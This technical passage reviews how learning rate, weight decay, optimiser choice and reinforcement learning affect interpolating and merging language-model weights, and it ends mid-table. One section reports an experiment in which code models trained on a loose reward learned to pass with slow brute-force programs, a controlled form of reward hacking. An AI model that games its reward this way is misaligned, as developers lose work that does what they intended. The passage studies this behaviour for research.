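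The two copies learn the same task, so the gain from averaging comes partly from differences between them. As the learning rate rose, the copies' internal features became less alike and averaging helped more. This fits Lin and colleagues' argument that averaging combines the models' features. With too much noise, however, the models no longer average well.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on satellite images at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The gain from averaging was about four times as large at the highest rate as at the lowest. But the highest rate produced the worst single models, and the most accurate merged model came from a middle rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. A merged model can therefore be poor even when the gain from averaging is large.

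Another experiment is closer to a base-to-aligned line. The team fine-tuned a pretrained image model twice on CIFAR-10 and added both task vectors to the starting model with the same coefficient α:

θ_start + α(τ₁ + τ₂).

Varying α moves the weights along the straight line through the starting model (α = 0) and the average of the two fine-tuned models (α = 0.5). A higher learning rate made accuracy less sensitive to α, up to the point where training became unstable. When the starting model was an earlier checkpoint from training on CIFAR-10 itself, a higher learning rate made accuracy more sensitive to α. The effect of learning rate may therefore depend on whether the model is trained on a new task after pretraining or continues its original task.

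In a small language model trained on children's stories, higher learning rates also made averaging more effective. The model had only two layers and started from random weights, so the result is weak evidence about post-training. Higher rates can thus make averaging two sibling models more useful, even though they can make a single full update overshoot, as Baumann and colleagues' experiment on books suggested.

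### Weight decay and the choice of optimiser

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, has a similar effect to the learning rate in networks with normalisation layers. Multiplying the weights before a normalisation layer by c leaves the output unchanged but divides their gradient by c. Because the weights are also c times as large, a plain gradient step changes them by only 1/c² as much relative to their size. Weight decay limits the weights' growth and so keeps this relative step size, the effective learning rate, from shrinking.

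On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, models trained with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ gained 1.2 points from averaging, compared with 0.5 for other values. A simple network without normalisation showed no such trend. In the small language model, the strongest weight decay, 0.1, gave the largest gain but slowed training. A weight decay of 0.01 still improved averaging without noticeably slowing training. As with the learning rate, too much weight decay made both the individual models and their merges fail.

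The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also affect the path between models. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, the standard choice for language models, with Muon, a newer alternative. AdamW scales the update of each weight separately, while Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole and makes the update about equally strong in every direction it acts on. Matrices trained with Muon are also more even than those trained with AdamW, which have a few directions that are much stronger than the rest.

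The team pretrained GPT-2 models of 30 to 50 million parameters from scratch with each optimiser on five text datasets. After re-alignment, the straight line between two models trained with the same optimiser had a loss barrier of 0.18 to 0.45, measured from the chord. A path with one bend, whose position the team optimised, reduced the barrier to 0.01 to 0.06. For a pair trained with different optimisers, the loss on a bent path went from 3.51 to 3.48 and never exceeded 3.55 at the points shown. The highest point was about 0.06 above the chord, so these small models could be joined across optimisers with little increase in loss, though not by a straight line.

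In theory, the optimiser can matter more. The paper constructs a problem for a network with two hidden units where AdamW and Muon favour separate sets of perfect solutions. Every path between the two sets, straight or curved, must reach a loss of at least one half. For sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, the paper proves that all the perfect solutions within the limits set by one optimiser's weight decay are connected, but the connecting path may be curved. Because the GPT-2 models shared no training, these results don't directly test a base model pretrained with one optimiser and post-trained with another.

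### Separating distance, duration and learning rate

Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives only a rough idea of how far a model has moved. If n steps of size η all point in the same direction, the model moves a distance of nη, but if their directions are unrelated, it moves about η√n. For example, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 100 steps at 10⁻⁴ have the same product, but if the directions are unrelated and step size is proportional to the learning rate, the second run moves the model about three times as far.

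Measurements by Horoi and colleagues are closer to the second case. The next table uses the variance they report for the fully fine-tuned CLIP experts. This variance averages the squared weight changes but counts only the largest 20% of changes in each expert. The square root of the variance gives the typical size of a change.

| Steps | Steps relative to 256 | Typical weight change relative to 256 steps |
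|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 2.53 |

The same learning rate schedule was stretched to fit each duration, so the product of rate and steps rose eightfold between 256 and 2,048 steps. The typical weight change rose only about 2.5-fold, slightly less than the square root of eight. If the curvature limit κ stayed the same, the formula for the ceiling on the loss deviation would give an increase of about 6.4-fold, compared with 64-fold for an estimate based on rate times steps.

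None of the main duration comparisons held distance or expert accuracy fixed. But Horoi and colleagues stopped some T5 experts early, and these happened to be about as accurate as the ones trained for much longer. All the T5 experts used the same constant learning rate.

| Training of T5 experts | Expert accuracy | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping (485 steps on average) | 82.3% | 63.4% | 75.0% | 76.9% |
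| 1,024 steps | 82.4% | 65.2% | 70.9% | 72.2% |
| 2,048 steps | 82.0% | 65.0% | 70.1% | 72.2% |

With task arithmetic and TIES, merges of the early-stopped experts are 4 to 5 points more accurate than merges of experts that trained for longer. Differences in average expert accuracy or learning rate can't explain this. The longer runs probably moved further from the base weights, which could explain it. The early-stopped experts also trained for different lengths of time on different tasks, and the team selected each one's best checkpoint on held-out data, which may have helped the merges too.

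The CIFAR-100 experiments come closest to comparing learning rates at equal accuracy. Models trained at rates of 0.2 and 0.01 both reached about 75% accuracy on their own, but averaging added 1.2 percentage points at the higher rate and 0.2 at the lower. Zhang, Theus and colleagues found a similar difference between small language models with about the same loss, although the models trained at the higher rate reached that loss sooner. They don't report the distances between the models in either comparison.

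At matched accuracy, more training steps and a higher learning rate had opposite effects on merging. If distance were the main cause in both cases, the effects should have been the same, since both changes usually move a model further. But the merges were very different. Horoi and colleagues combined experts in seven tasks, while the learning-rate comparison averaged two copies trained on one task, where some difference between the models is useful.

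The CLIP experiments narrow this gap because they also include merges of experts in two different tasks. Both experts trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) at learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Merges improved when the rate, and with it the product of rate and steps, tripled from the lowest value to the middle one, and got worse when it roughly tripled again. At rates below 10⁻⁵, the satellite-image expert trained for up to 100 epochs so that it would still fit its training data, so these runs don't separate the effect of a lower rate from that of longer training.

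## What long reinforcement learning does to the path

Some reasoning models go through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning (RL). Most measurements suggest that RL changes a model less than SFT does, even over long runs. Long RL could still move the weights so far that linear interpolation back to the starting weights breaks down. Few studies have tested the interpolated models, and none of those described here tests the whole interpolation line as a single RL run gets longer.

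### One policy-gradient update

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. The current model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update moves the weights roughly in the direction

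Σ advantage(y)·∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y. This makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If seven of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

Three things limit how far such updates move a model. The most basic is that the model trains on its own answers (on-policy data). It already assigns these answers fairly high probability, so an update mostly shifts probability between things it already does. SFT on text from another source may instead require the model to produce tokens to which it assigns very low probability.

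Saturating rewards are another limit. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that eight independent answers all get the same score is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% for p = 0.5, 43% for p = 0.9 and 92% for p = 0.99, so a model that has mastered its training questions learns little more from them. But this limit is loose. A rare mistake still has a large advantage, because the advantage formula divides by a small standard deviation. AdamW also rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so weaker gradients don't lead to proportionally smaller steps. Developers can also add harder questions.

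Many RL algorithms also subtract a penalty from the reward:

objective = average reward − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the model RL started from.

### Dropping the penalty

With the penalty, the best possible policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(reward(y)/β). If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, this policy's odds of answering correctly are e^(1/β) times the reference model's. For example, a model that starts at 20% accuracy with β = 0.5 should end at about 65%, however long training lasts.

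Some recent algorithms set β to zero but still clip the updates. In Baumann and colleagues' version of GRPO, an answer stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 28%, or down once it has fallen by 20%. Clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself, so it limits each step but not the total change over thousands of steps. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on the divergence from one on-policy update that holds even without the penalty. This bound also doesn't limit the total change over a long run.

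Even without the penalty, the model's drift may be limited. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that in a simplified setting with rewards of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting one. If the starting model succeeds with probability p and the policy is unrestricted, the closest perfect policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Its divergence from the start, KL(π‖π₀), is −ln p, or 1.6 nats for p = 0.2 and 4.6 nats for p = 0.01. The proof assumes a fixed set of questions and a convex family of policies, which a transformer doesn't provide in general.

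In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without the penalty. The share of weights that stayed the same was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The penalty therefore had little effect on how many weights changed, but these figures don't measure how far the weights moved.

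### Divergence in outputs

*RL's Razor* also tests whether RL preserves old abilities better than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. As RL models got better at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. SFT models reached similar accuracy on the new task, but their scores on the unrelated benchmarks fell much more, especially after training on mathematics.

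The team built a small test with handwritten digits to find out what predicts this loss. A network was shown a digit and had to name any digit that matched it in being even or odd, so many different policies were perfect. The team measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned earlier. The next table gives the share of variation in forgetting that each measure explained.

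| Measure of change | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

For the language models, KL(π₀‖π) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relation across its own models, methods and datasets. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. GRPO again produced less divergence and less forgetting than SFT, but larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

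On-policy data seems to explain most of the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried two other methods on the chemistry questions. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other used both good and bad answers from outside sources and behaved like SFT. In the digit test, SFT on labels chosen to minimise KL caused even less forgetting than RL. So reinforcement learning isn't necessary for low forgetting if the training data stays close to what the model would produce.

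The theorem minimises KL(π‖π₀), but the best measured predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), which becomes infinite if the final policy never gives an answer that the original sometimes gave. A perfect policy of the kind in the theorem never gives a wrong answer, so KL(π₀‖π) is infinite if the original sometimes gave one. The two measures ranked models similarly in the digit test, but they might not do so after very long training.

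### Why low divergence doesn't guarantee a usable line

For a small weight change Δ, the divergence in outputs is approximately

KL ≈ ½·ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in its weights. As with the curvature of the loss, the direction of Δ matters as well as its length, so it isn't surprising that plain weight distance predicted forgetting poorly.

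Performance can collapse between two endpoints even when the divergence between them is low. In the earlier example with two swapped hidden units, the networks had zero divergence but their average was useless. A small KL after RL is therefore a good sign for interpolation only if the weights have also stayed close enough for the approximation to hold along the whole line.

### How many weights change

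Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed, counting two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a pretrained model for over 8,000 steps, kept 86% of its weights unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

These percentages depend on rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which rounding can erase a change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed the same, but hardly any weights stayed exactly equal. Zhu and colleagues got a similar result by raising the learning rate, which made more of the changes large enough to survive rounding.

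An absolute tolerance also misses changes to very small weights. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL on mathematics, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% unchanged weights with a fixed threshold. Zhu and colleagues scale the tolerance to the size of each weight and report 53.8%. The next table uses this stricter count.

| Before | After | Training | Unchanged weights |
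|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | RL | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | RL, over 3,000 steps | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason SFT model | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason RL model | RL | 68.3% |

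Nvidia's ProRL is an unusually long reinforcement learning (RL) run on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It changed about 62% of the weights, compared with 46% to 55% for three other RL models trained from the same checkpoint. The higher share may come from the longer run, the broader data, or both.

Measurements within single runs also show more weights changing over time. In a run with an RL method called PRIME, Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share of unchanged weights fall and then begin to level off near 80%. Wu, Li and colleagues found that this share fell gradually during PPO, another RL algorithm, in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, while accuracy went up and down. Zhu and colleagues compared one run at 240, 720 and 1,200 steps. More weights had changed at each point, but the changes stayed concentrated in the same rows and columns of the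 weight matrices.

Changing 1% of a model's weights by ten units each moves it as far as changing all of them by one unit, so the number of changed weights doesn't measure how far the model has moved. Interpolation can also work well when most weights have changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left under 8% of the weights unchanged in Zephyr-7B-β, yet Lin and colleagues got a strong trade-off by averaging that model with its SFT version.

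### Which part of the update carries the gain

The directions of the changes may matter more than their number. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix connects them. Zhu and colleagues find that SFT rotates the base model's strongest directions more than RLVR does, and that RLVR mostly avoids changing the individual weights that contribute most to them. Training only those weights with RL went badly, while training only the other, smaller weights closely followed ordinary RL.

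They interpret this as RL moving through directions of low curvature. If they are right, ΔᵀHΔ should be small for an RL update, and the loss should stay close to the chord. But their evidence is about the weight matrices and the course of training, and doesn't include the loss of models interpolated between the start and end of RL.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*. Their method keeps the strongest part of each matrix's update in a finished RL model and projects it onto the singular directions of the starting model. For each RL model, they looked for the smallest share of directions that kept accuracy on two mathematics competitions about the same. The last two columns of the next table show the gain that remains after filtering, divided by the full gain from RL.

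| RL model | Share of directions kept | AIME'25 before RL | After RL | After filtering | Gain kept, AIME'25 | Gain kept, AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 1% | 24.0% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 89% | 99% |
| Polaris (4B) | 10% | 63.4% | 75.2% | 72.2% | 75% | 88% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 87% | 87% |
| OLMo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 30% | 19.6% | 36.9% | 36.6% | 98% | 96% |

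Zhang, Yu and colleagues say the method preserves over 99% of post-training performance, but that figure includes the accuracy the model had before RL. The loss is larger relative to the improvement from RL alone, though a small part of the update still produces most of that improvement. The last model, which went through RL directly from a pretrained base, needed a much larger share of directions than the others.

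This fits with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that RL updates have almost full rank, because rank counts every direction in which a matrix acts, however weakly. For example, a matrix with one direction of strength 100 and 999 of strength 0.1 has rank 1,000, but the strong direction accounts for 99.9% of its squared length.

The disagreement with Zhu and colleagues is harder to resolve. They examine where most changes occur, while the filtering experiment tests which changes are enough to preserve accuracy on mathematics. If only 5% of an update lay in the base model's strongest directions but produced most of the gain, both findings could be right. The definitions also differ, since Zhu and colleagues examine individual weights and Zhang, Yu and colleagues examine whole directions.

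The filtering method may also rely less on the strongest directions than its description suggests. The algorithm uses only the top directions of the starting model, but the definition uses all of them. DeepScaleR's main weight matrices have at most 1,536 directions each. Connecting the top 1% on each side would take about 15 × 15 = 225 numbers per matrix, or roughly 44,000 for all 196 matrices, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues report 9 million. If they projected onto all the directions, the projection would change nothing in a square matrix of full rank, and most of the filtering would come from simplifying the update. However, they report that simplifying the update without projection worked less well, which counts against this explanation.

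Filtering can remove a large part of an RL update without much harm to accuracy. On AIME'24, filtered DeepScaleR even solved more problems than the full RL model when each had at least two attempts per problem, and filtered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think did so from four attempts. With 256 attempts, filtering raised the number of problems solved at least once only from 25 to 26 out of 30. The filtered models don't lie on the line between the starting weights and the full RL weights, because filtering removes some parts of the update completely and keeps others at full strength, while interpolation shrinks every part equally.

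### Interpolating between two RL models

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, interpolated linearly between two models that had both been trained with RL. They trained models to solve competitive programming problems, always starting from the same SFT checkpoint. In some runs, a program had to pass every test to earn a reward. In others, it only had to pass tests with small inputs, so slow, brute-force code could earn the reward. This is a controlled form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the reward without doing what its developers intended.

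The researchers then tested all the models on the full set of tests. On hard problems, stricter rewards led to fewer programs running out of time or memory but more wrong answers, and the share of problems solved stayed about the same. Some slow programs may also have been wrong, so the researchers gave them 100 times as long to run and had a language model judge those that still didn't finish. This reclassified 5% to 32% of the resource failures as wrong answers but did not change the trade-off.

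Interpolating between a model trained with a loose reward and one trained with a strict reward produced the same trade-off as the separate training runs. With α = 0 for the loose model and α = 1 for the strict one, the share of hard problems solved by the 32-billion-parameter model with access to a Python tool was nearly flat from α = −0.5 to α = 1.5. Much further out, this share fell because the model used up its token limit without producing a valid answer. The safe range of α was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model.

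A flat average can hide changes on individual problems. Across the range of α tested, models solved 24% of the hard problems at every value, 29% at none, and the remaining 47% at only some. Extrapolating to α = 2 also made correct programs 14% faster on average than the strict model's, across problems that both models solved.

This is good evidence that two RL models with a common start can have a usable line between them, even if one has learned to exploit its reward. It isn't the case for every pair, since Wu, Li and colleagues found that merging two RL models lowered their accuracy on school-level mathematics. Nor does it test the line back to the SFT checkpoint. A model between the two has the weights

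θ_SFT + (1 − α)·τ_loose + α·τ_strict,

so the two RL updates always have a combined weight of 1. If the updates are similar, the whole line stays about as far from the SFT checkpoint as the RL models themselves. The difference τ_strict − τ_loose may also be much shorter than either update, which would make both interpolation and extrapolation easier.

### Scaling back SFT and GRPO updates

Baumann and colleagues provide a more direct test of moving back towards the starting point after RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four kinds of puzzle in turn, including small sudokus and arithmetic problems, and applied their method of keeping only a fraction λ of each update. They did this with SFT on worked solutions from a stronger model and with GRPO without a KL penalty.

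Baumann and colleagues compared scores immediately before and after scaling back each update. After SFT, scaling back recovered much of the performance lost on the other puzzles, and for several values of λ this gain outweighed the loss on the current puzzle. After GRPO, it recovered little, usually less than was lost on the current puzzle. They attribute this to on-policy training having done less damage, which left less to recover. A small recovery after RL is therefore not evidence that linear interpolation has broken down.

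The comparison doesn't isolate RL as the cause, because the learning rate was 50 times as high for SFT. The longest SFT runs on one puzzle had 256 steps, and the longest GRPO runs had 1,024 minibatches. If each minibatch gave one update and step size was proportional to the learning rate, SFT could have moved the model about 12 times as far if all the steps pointed the same way, or 25 times as far if their directions were unrelated. This larger movement may explain part of the difference in forgetting.

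Over the whole sequence of puzzles, partial updates helped GRPO. Keeping 60% of each update gave the best average improvement for runs of both 256 and 1,024 minibatches. If longer training had only lengthened the update without changing its direction, the best fraction should have fallen. The comparison is rough, though, because the fractions tested were 0.2 apart and scaling back one update also changed the starting point for the next. A related on-policy method, in which the model learned from feedback on its own answers, did best when keeping only 20% or 40% of each update, so the full update isn't always the best choice in on-policy training.

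### Returning towards the start during RLHF

Developers can also interpolate repeatedly during RL instead of waiting until the end. WARP (Ramé et al., 2024) does this for RLHF. In each round, it trains several copies of a model separately, each with a KL penalty towards a moving average of its own weights. It then merges the copies by spherical interpolation and moves the merged weights partway back along a straight line to the weights that began the round. The next round starts from there.

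With Google's Gemma models, the method achieved higher rewards for a given divergence from the starting model. Returning partway after each round can therefore be useful during RLHF, but it also keeps each interpolation line short. If each round keeps half of its update, ten rounds move the model only half as far as the same ten updates at full strength. We therefore can't tell from these results whether one long, uninterrupted run would leave an equally usable line.

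### Why released reasoning models can't settle the question

None of these experiments isolates the effect of RL length and measures the whole line back to the starting model, so they neither show nor rule out a collapse caused by long RL alone. They also neither show nor rule out a collapse caused by reward over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls. Zheng and colleagues come closest with their loose rewards, but they interpolate between two RL models.

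A curve between a pretrained model and a released reasoning model wouldn't answer the question, because most such models have been through both SFT and RL. On that line, the interpolated weights are

θ_base + λ·τ_SFT + λ·τ_RL.

If the curve collapsed, SFT could be responsible. For ProRL this would be a serious possibility, since the SFT stage before it had already changed 97% of the weights. The two stages could also interact. RL learned τ_RL on top of the full SFT update, but at λ = 0.5 the model has only half of each update. Interpolation could fail there even if it worked well across each stage separately. For the same reasons, we can't attribute the dip between Qwen3-4B's Instruct and Thinking models to RL.

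DeepSeek-R1-Zero avoids the mixture because its RL started directly from the pretrained model and ran for thousands of steps. Mukherjee and colleagues measured it only at the two endpoints.

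## Conflicts between task vectors

Two updates to the same model conflict when one raises a weight and the other lowers it, because adding them cancels part of each. Interpolating between a base model and its aligned version involves only one task vector, but conflicts can arise when that vector is the sum of updates from several training stages, or when developers merge separately fine-tuned models.

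### One coefficient for two stages

Suppose post-training consists of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. With a separate coefficient for each stage, the weights are

θ(a, b) = θ_base + a·τ_SFT + b·τ_RL.

The base model is at a = b = 0, the SFT checkpoint at a = 1, b = 0, and the aligned model at a = b = 1. Interpolating from base to aligned reaches only the models with a = b, so it never passes through the SFT checkpoint and can't weaken the SFT update while keeping the RL update at full strength. Lin and colleagues instead averaged the weights from before and after RLHF, which keeps a at 1 and varies b between 0 and 1.

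A simple example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the two updates don't interact and the change in loss is

−0.4a + a²/2 − b + b²/2.

The best model scales the SFT update by a = 0.4 and the RL update by b = 1, and its loss is 0.58 lower than the base model's. If both updates share a single coefficient, the best value is 0.7, which lowers the loss by only 0.49 because it applies too much of the SFT update and too little of the RL update.

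Updates with opposite signs may be harmless when the training stages are consecutive. If SFT raises a weight by 0.4 and RL then lowers it by 0.2, the aligned model keeps a net increase of 0.2. RL started from the SFT weights, so the reduction may be a useful correction. When both stages start separately from the base model, neither update has adapted to the other, and no training run has produced the model at a = b = 1.

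### How TIES settles a disagreement

TIES-Merging (Yadav et al., 2023) is the best-known method for handling sign conflicts. It trims the smallest entries in each task vector to zero, elects a sign for each weight from the sum of the remaining entries, and averages the entries with that sign. The next table shows these three steps for two task vectors with three entries each.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
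|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.02 |
| Task vector B | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Plain mean | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.005 |
| Sign election without trimming | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| Sign election after trimming | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

For the first weight, the entries add up to 0.2, so the merge takes the positive sign and keeps only A's change, at full strength. The plain mean would keep a quarter of it. The merged value of 0.4 is 0.6 away from B's value of −0.2, while the plain mean would be 0.3 away from both A's and B's values. Sign election therefore makes most sense when the smaller change matters less to its task.

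With only one task vector, sign election does nothing, and TIES reduces to trimming. TIES also works poorly for consecutive training stages. In the earlier example, where SFT raised a weight by 0.4 and RL lowered it by 0.2, TIES would restore the full 0.4 increase, removing the RL correction.

### Combining separate SFT and RLVR updates

In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study the two-coefficient form directly. They used two public models that other researchers had trained on problems from the same mathematics collection, one with SFT and one with RLVR. Both training runs started from the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so neither update builds on the other.

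The SFT task vector was about 30 times as long as the RLVR one, and the two had opposite signs at 44.91% of the weights. Two unrelated vectors with random signs would disagree at 50% of the weights, so 44.91% isn't evidence of unusual conflict, though Yuan, Xiao and colleagues call this severe interference. The same applies to their joint training measurements, in which the SFT and RL gradients conflicted at 50.5% of the weights on average.

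Keeping only the largest entries of both vectors sharply reduces the number of sign conflicts. Of the largest 10% of entries in the RLVR vector, 48.33% had the opposite sign in the full SFT vector. That share fell to 7.1% when the SFT vector was also cut to its largest 10%.

Most of this drop follows from how conflict is measured. An entry set to zero has no sign, so it can't conflict. If the two sets of large entries were unrelated, only 10% of the RLVR entries would overlap with a surviving SFT entry, and half of those would conflict by chance, which gives 5%. The measured 7.1% is slightly higher and would fit an overlap of about 14% with random signs. Sparsification therefore reduces the overlap between the two updates, but the figures don't show that the remaining entries agree in sign.

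Their merging method, DoTS, keeps the largest 30% of entries in each vector and rescales each vector to its original length. It then searches for the two coefficients, each between 0 and 2. For each candidate pair, the merged model answers 64 unlabelled questions several times, and the search favours coefficients that produce consistent answers. The search also checks perplexity, because a model can be consistently wrong.

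| Model | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.0 |
| SFT model | 44.1 |
| RLVR model | 45.5 |
| SFT followed by RL | 48.2 |
| Both updates added at full strength | 47.8 |
| Both added at full strength after sparsification | 48.7 |
| Coefficients from the search, no sparsification | 49.1 |
| Coefficients from the search, with sparsification | 49.3 |
| TIES | 37.8 |

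Adding the two updates gives a better model than either source, even though the updates have opposite signs on almost half of their entries, so the disagreement did little visible harm. Sparsification adds 0.9 points at fixed coefficients but only 0.2 after the search. In separate tests, keeping only the largest 10% of each source model's update lowered its score by no more than about a point, so most entries contribute very little to these scores.

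The search gave very different coefficients for SFT (0.79) and RLVR (1.82). Even so, the SFT part of the merged update was about 13 times as long as the RLVR part. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the coefficients were 0.51 and 1.54, but for one of the merges on Llama-3.1-8B they were 0.92 and 0.58. So RL updates don't always need to be scaled up.

Using separate coefficients improves the score by only 1.3 points without sparsification and 0.6 with it, compared with adding both updates at full strength. The final score varied by about as much, from 47.7 to 49.3, depending on how the team selected the 64 questions.

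What the two source models have learned seems to matter more. On Llama-3.1-8B, an SFT model trained only on the easier problems scored 7.9, the RL model 8.6 and their merge 9.9. A second SFT model, also trained on harder problems, scored 17.3, and its merge with the same RL model scored 22.6.

TIES scored 37.8, worse than either source model. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the long SFT vector dominates the sign election and outweighs the RLVR update. That would explain a score close to the SFT model's 44.1, but not one so far below it. The averaging step may add to the damage, because a tiny RLVR entry can nearly halve the SFT change if it has the same sign. If SFT changes a weight by 0.30 and RLVR changes it by 0.01, TIES gives 0.155, but if RLVR changes it by −0.01, TIES gives 0.30. The score rose to 48.4 when the team used their own sparsification inside TIES, which leaves far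 fewer weights where both vectors have an entry.

### Do RL updates conflict less?

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how well SFT and RL models merge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and search-result ranking, with one set of models using SFT and the other GRPO. They then merged the models in pairs and measured how much of its score each model lost on its own task.

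Performance dropped far more on the puzzles than on the other tasks, so the next table also gives the losses without them. The losses are calculated from the published task scores because the paper's overall SFT average of 61.5 doesn't match the average of the five task scores, which is 65.1.

| Merging method | SFT, five tasks | RL, five tasks | SFT, without puzzles | RL, without puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
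| Averaging | 26% | 17% | 13% | 5% |
| Task arithmetic | 22% | 8% | 13% | 2% |
| TIES | 23% | 7% | 11% | 2% |
| DARE+TIES | 23% | 7% | 11% | 2% |

RL models lose less with every method. Two other RL algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE++, gave similar results on mathematics, code and instruction following. So did base models with 3 and 24 billion parameters.

Sign conflict doesn't seem to be the main reason RL models lose more with averaging than with TIES, because task arithmetic ignores signs and does almost as well as TIES. Task arithmetic used a coefficient of 0.7, while averaging two models scales each update by 0.5, so the larger coefficient may explain the difference.

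To measure conflict, Ren and colleagues multiply the two task vectors entry by entry, keep the negative products and take their length:

conflict norm = √( Σ (τ₁ₖ·τ₂ₖ)² ), summed over the weights k where τ₁ₖ·τ₂ₖ < 0.

For the two vectors in the TIES example, the products are −0.08, 0.03 and −0.0002, so the conflict norm is 0.08. The tiny third entry barely affects the norm, which is an advantage over counting signs.

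The conflict norm also depends heavily on the length of the updates. Dividing both vectors by ten makes the conflict norm a hundred times smaller, although every sign stays the same. The mathematics and code updates had lengths of 6.50 and 7.75 after SFT, compared with 0.78 and 0.71 after RL. If the RL vectors were simply shorter copies of the SFT vectors, their conflict norm would be about 91 times smaller. Ren and colleagues plot a conflict norm that grows much more slowly for RL, but because of this dependence on length, the slower growth is not separate evidence that RL updates point in more compatible directions. Dividing the conflict norm by the norm of all the products, positive and negative, would remove the effect of length.

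Ren and colleagues also tested the effect of direction more directly. Starting from a trained model, they moved its weights either towards a merge with another task's model or the same distance in a random direction. The random move did little harm to SFT or RL models. The move towards the merge hurt the SFT models but not the RL models. The direction of the other task's update therefore matters for SFT. The RL models could have been unharmed because the other task's update had a compatible direction or because the move was shorter. Scaling the RL updates to the length of the SFT ones before merging would help to separate these explanations.

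The training recipes also differed in ways that favour RL. Ren and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for SFT as for RL. They also fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction data before RL, to give it basic skills. All the RL models therefore shared abilities that merging was unlikely to remove, while the SFT models had to learn those abilities separately.

### The vanishing advantage

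Ren and colleagues' main theoretical explanation relies on rewards saturating, which leaves RL with less to learn as the model succeeds more often. They define the advantage as reward minus expected reward and prove that its average size is at most the reward's standard deviation. The advantage is therefore zero if the model gets the highest possible reward every time.

If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model answers correctly with probability p, the average size is exactly 2p(1 − p). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives 2√(p(1 − p)).

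| Probability of a correct answer | Average advantage, plain | Average advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
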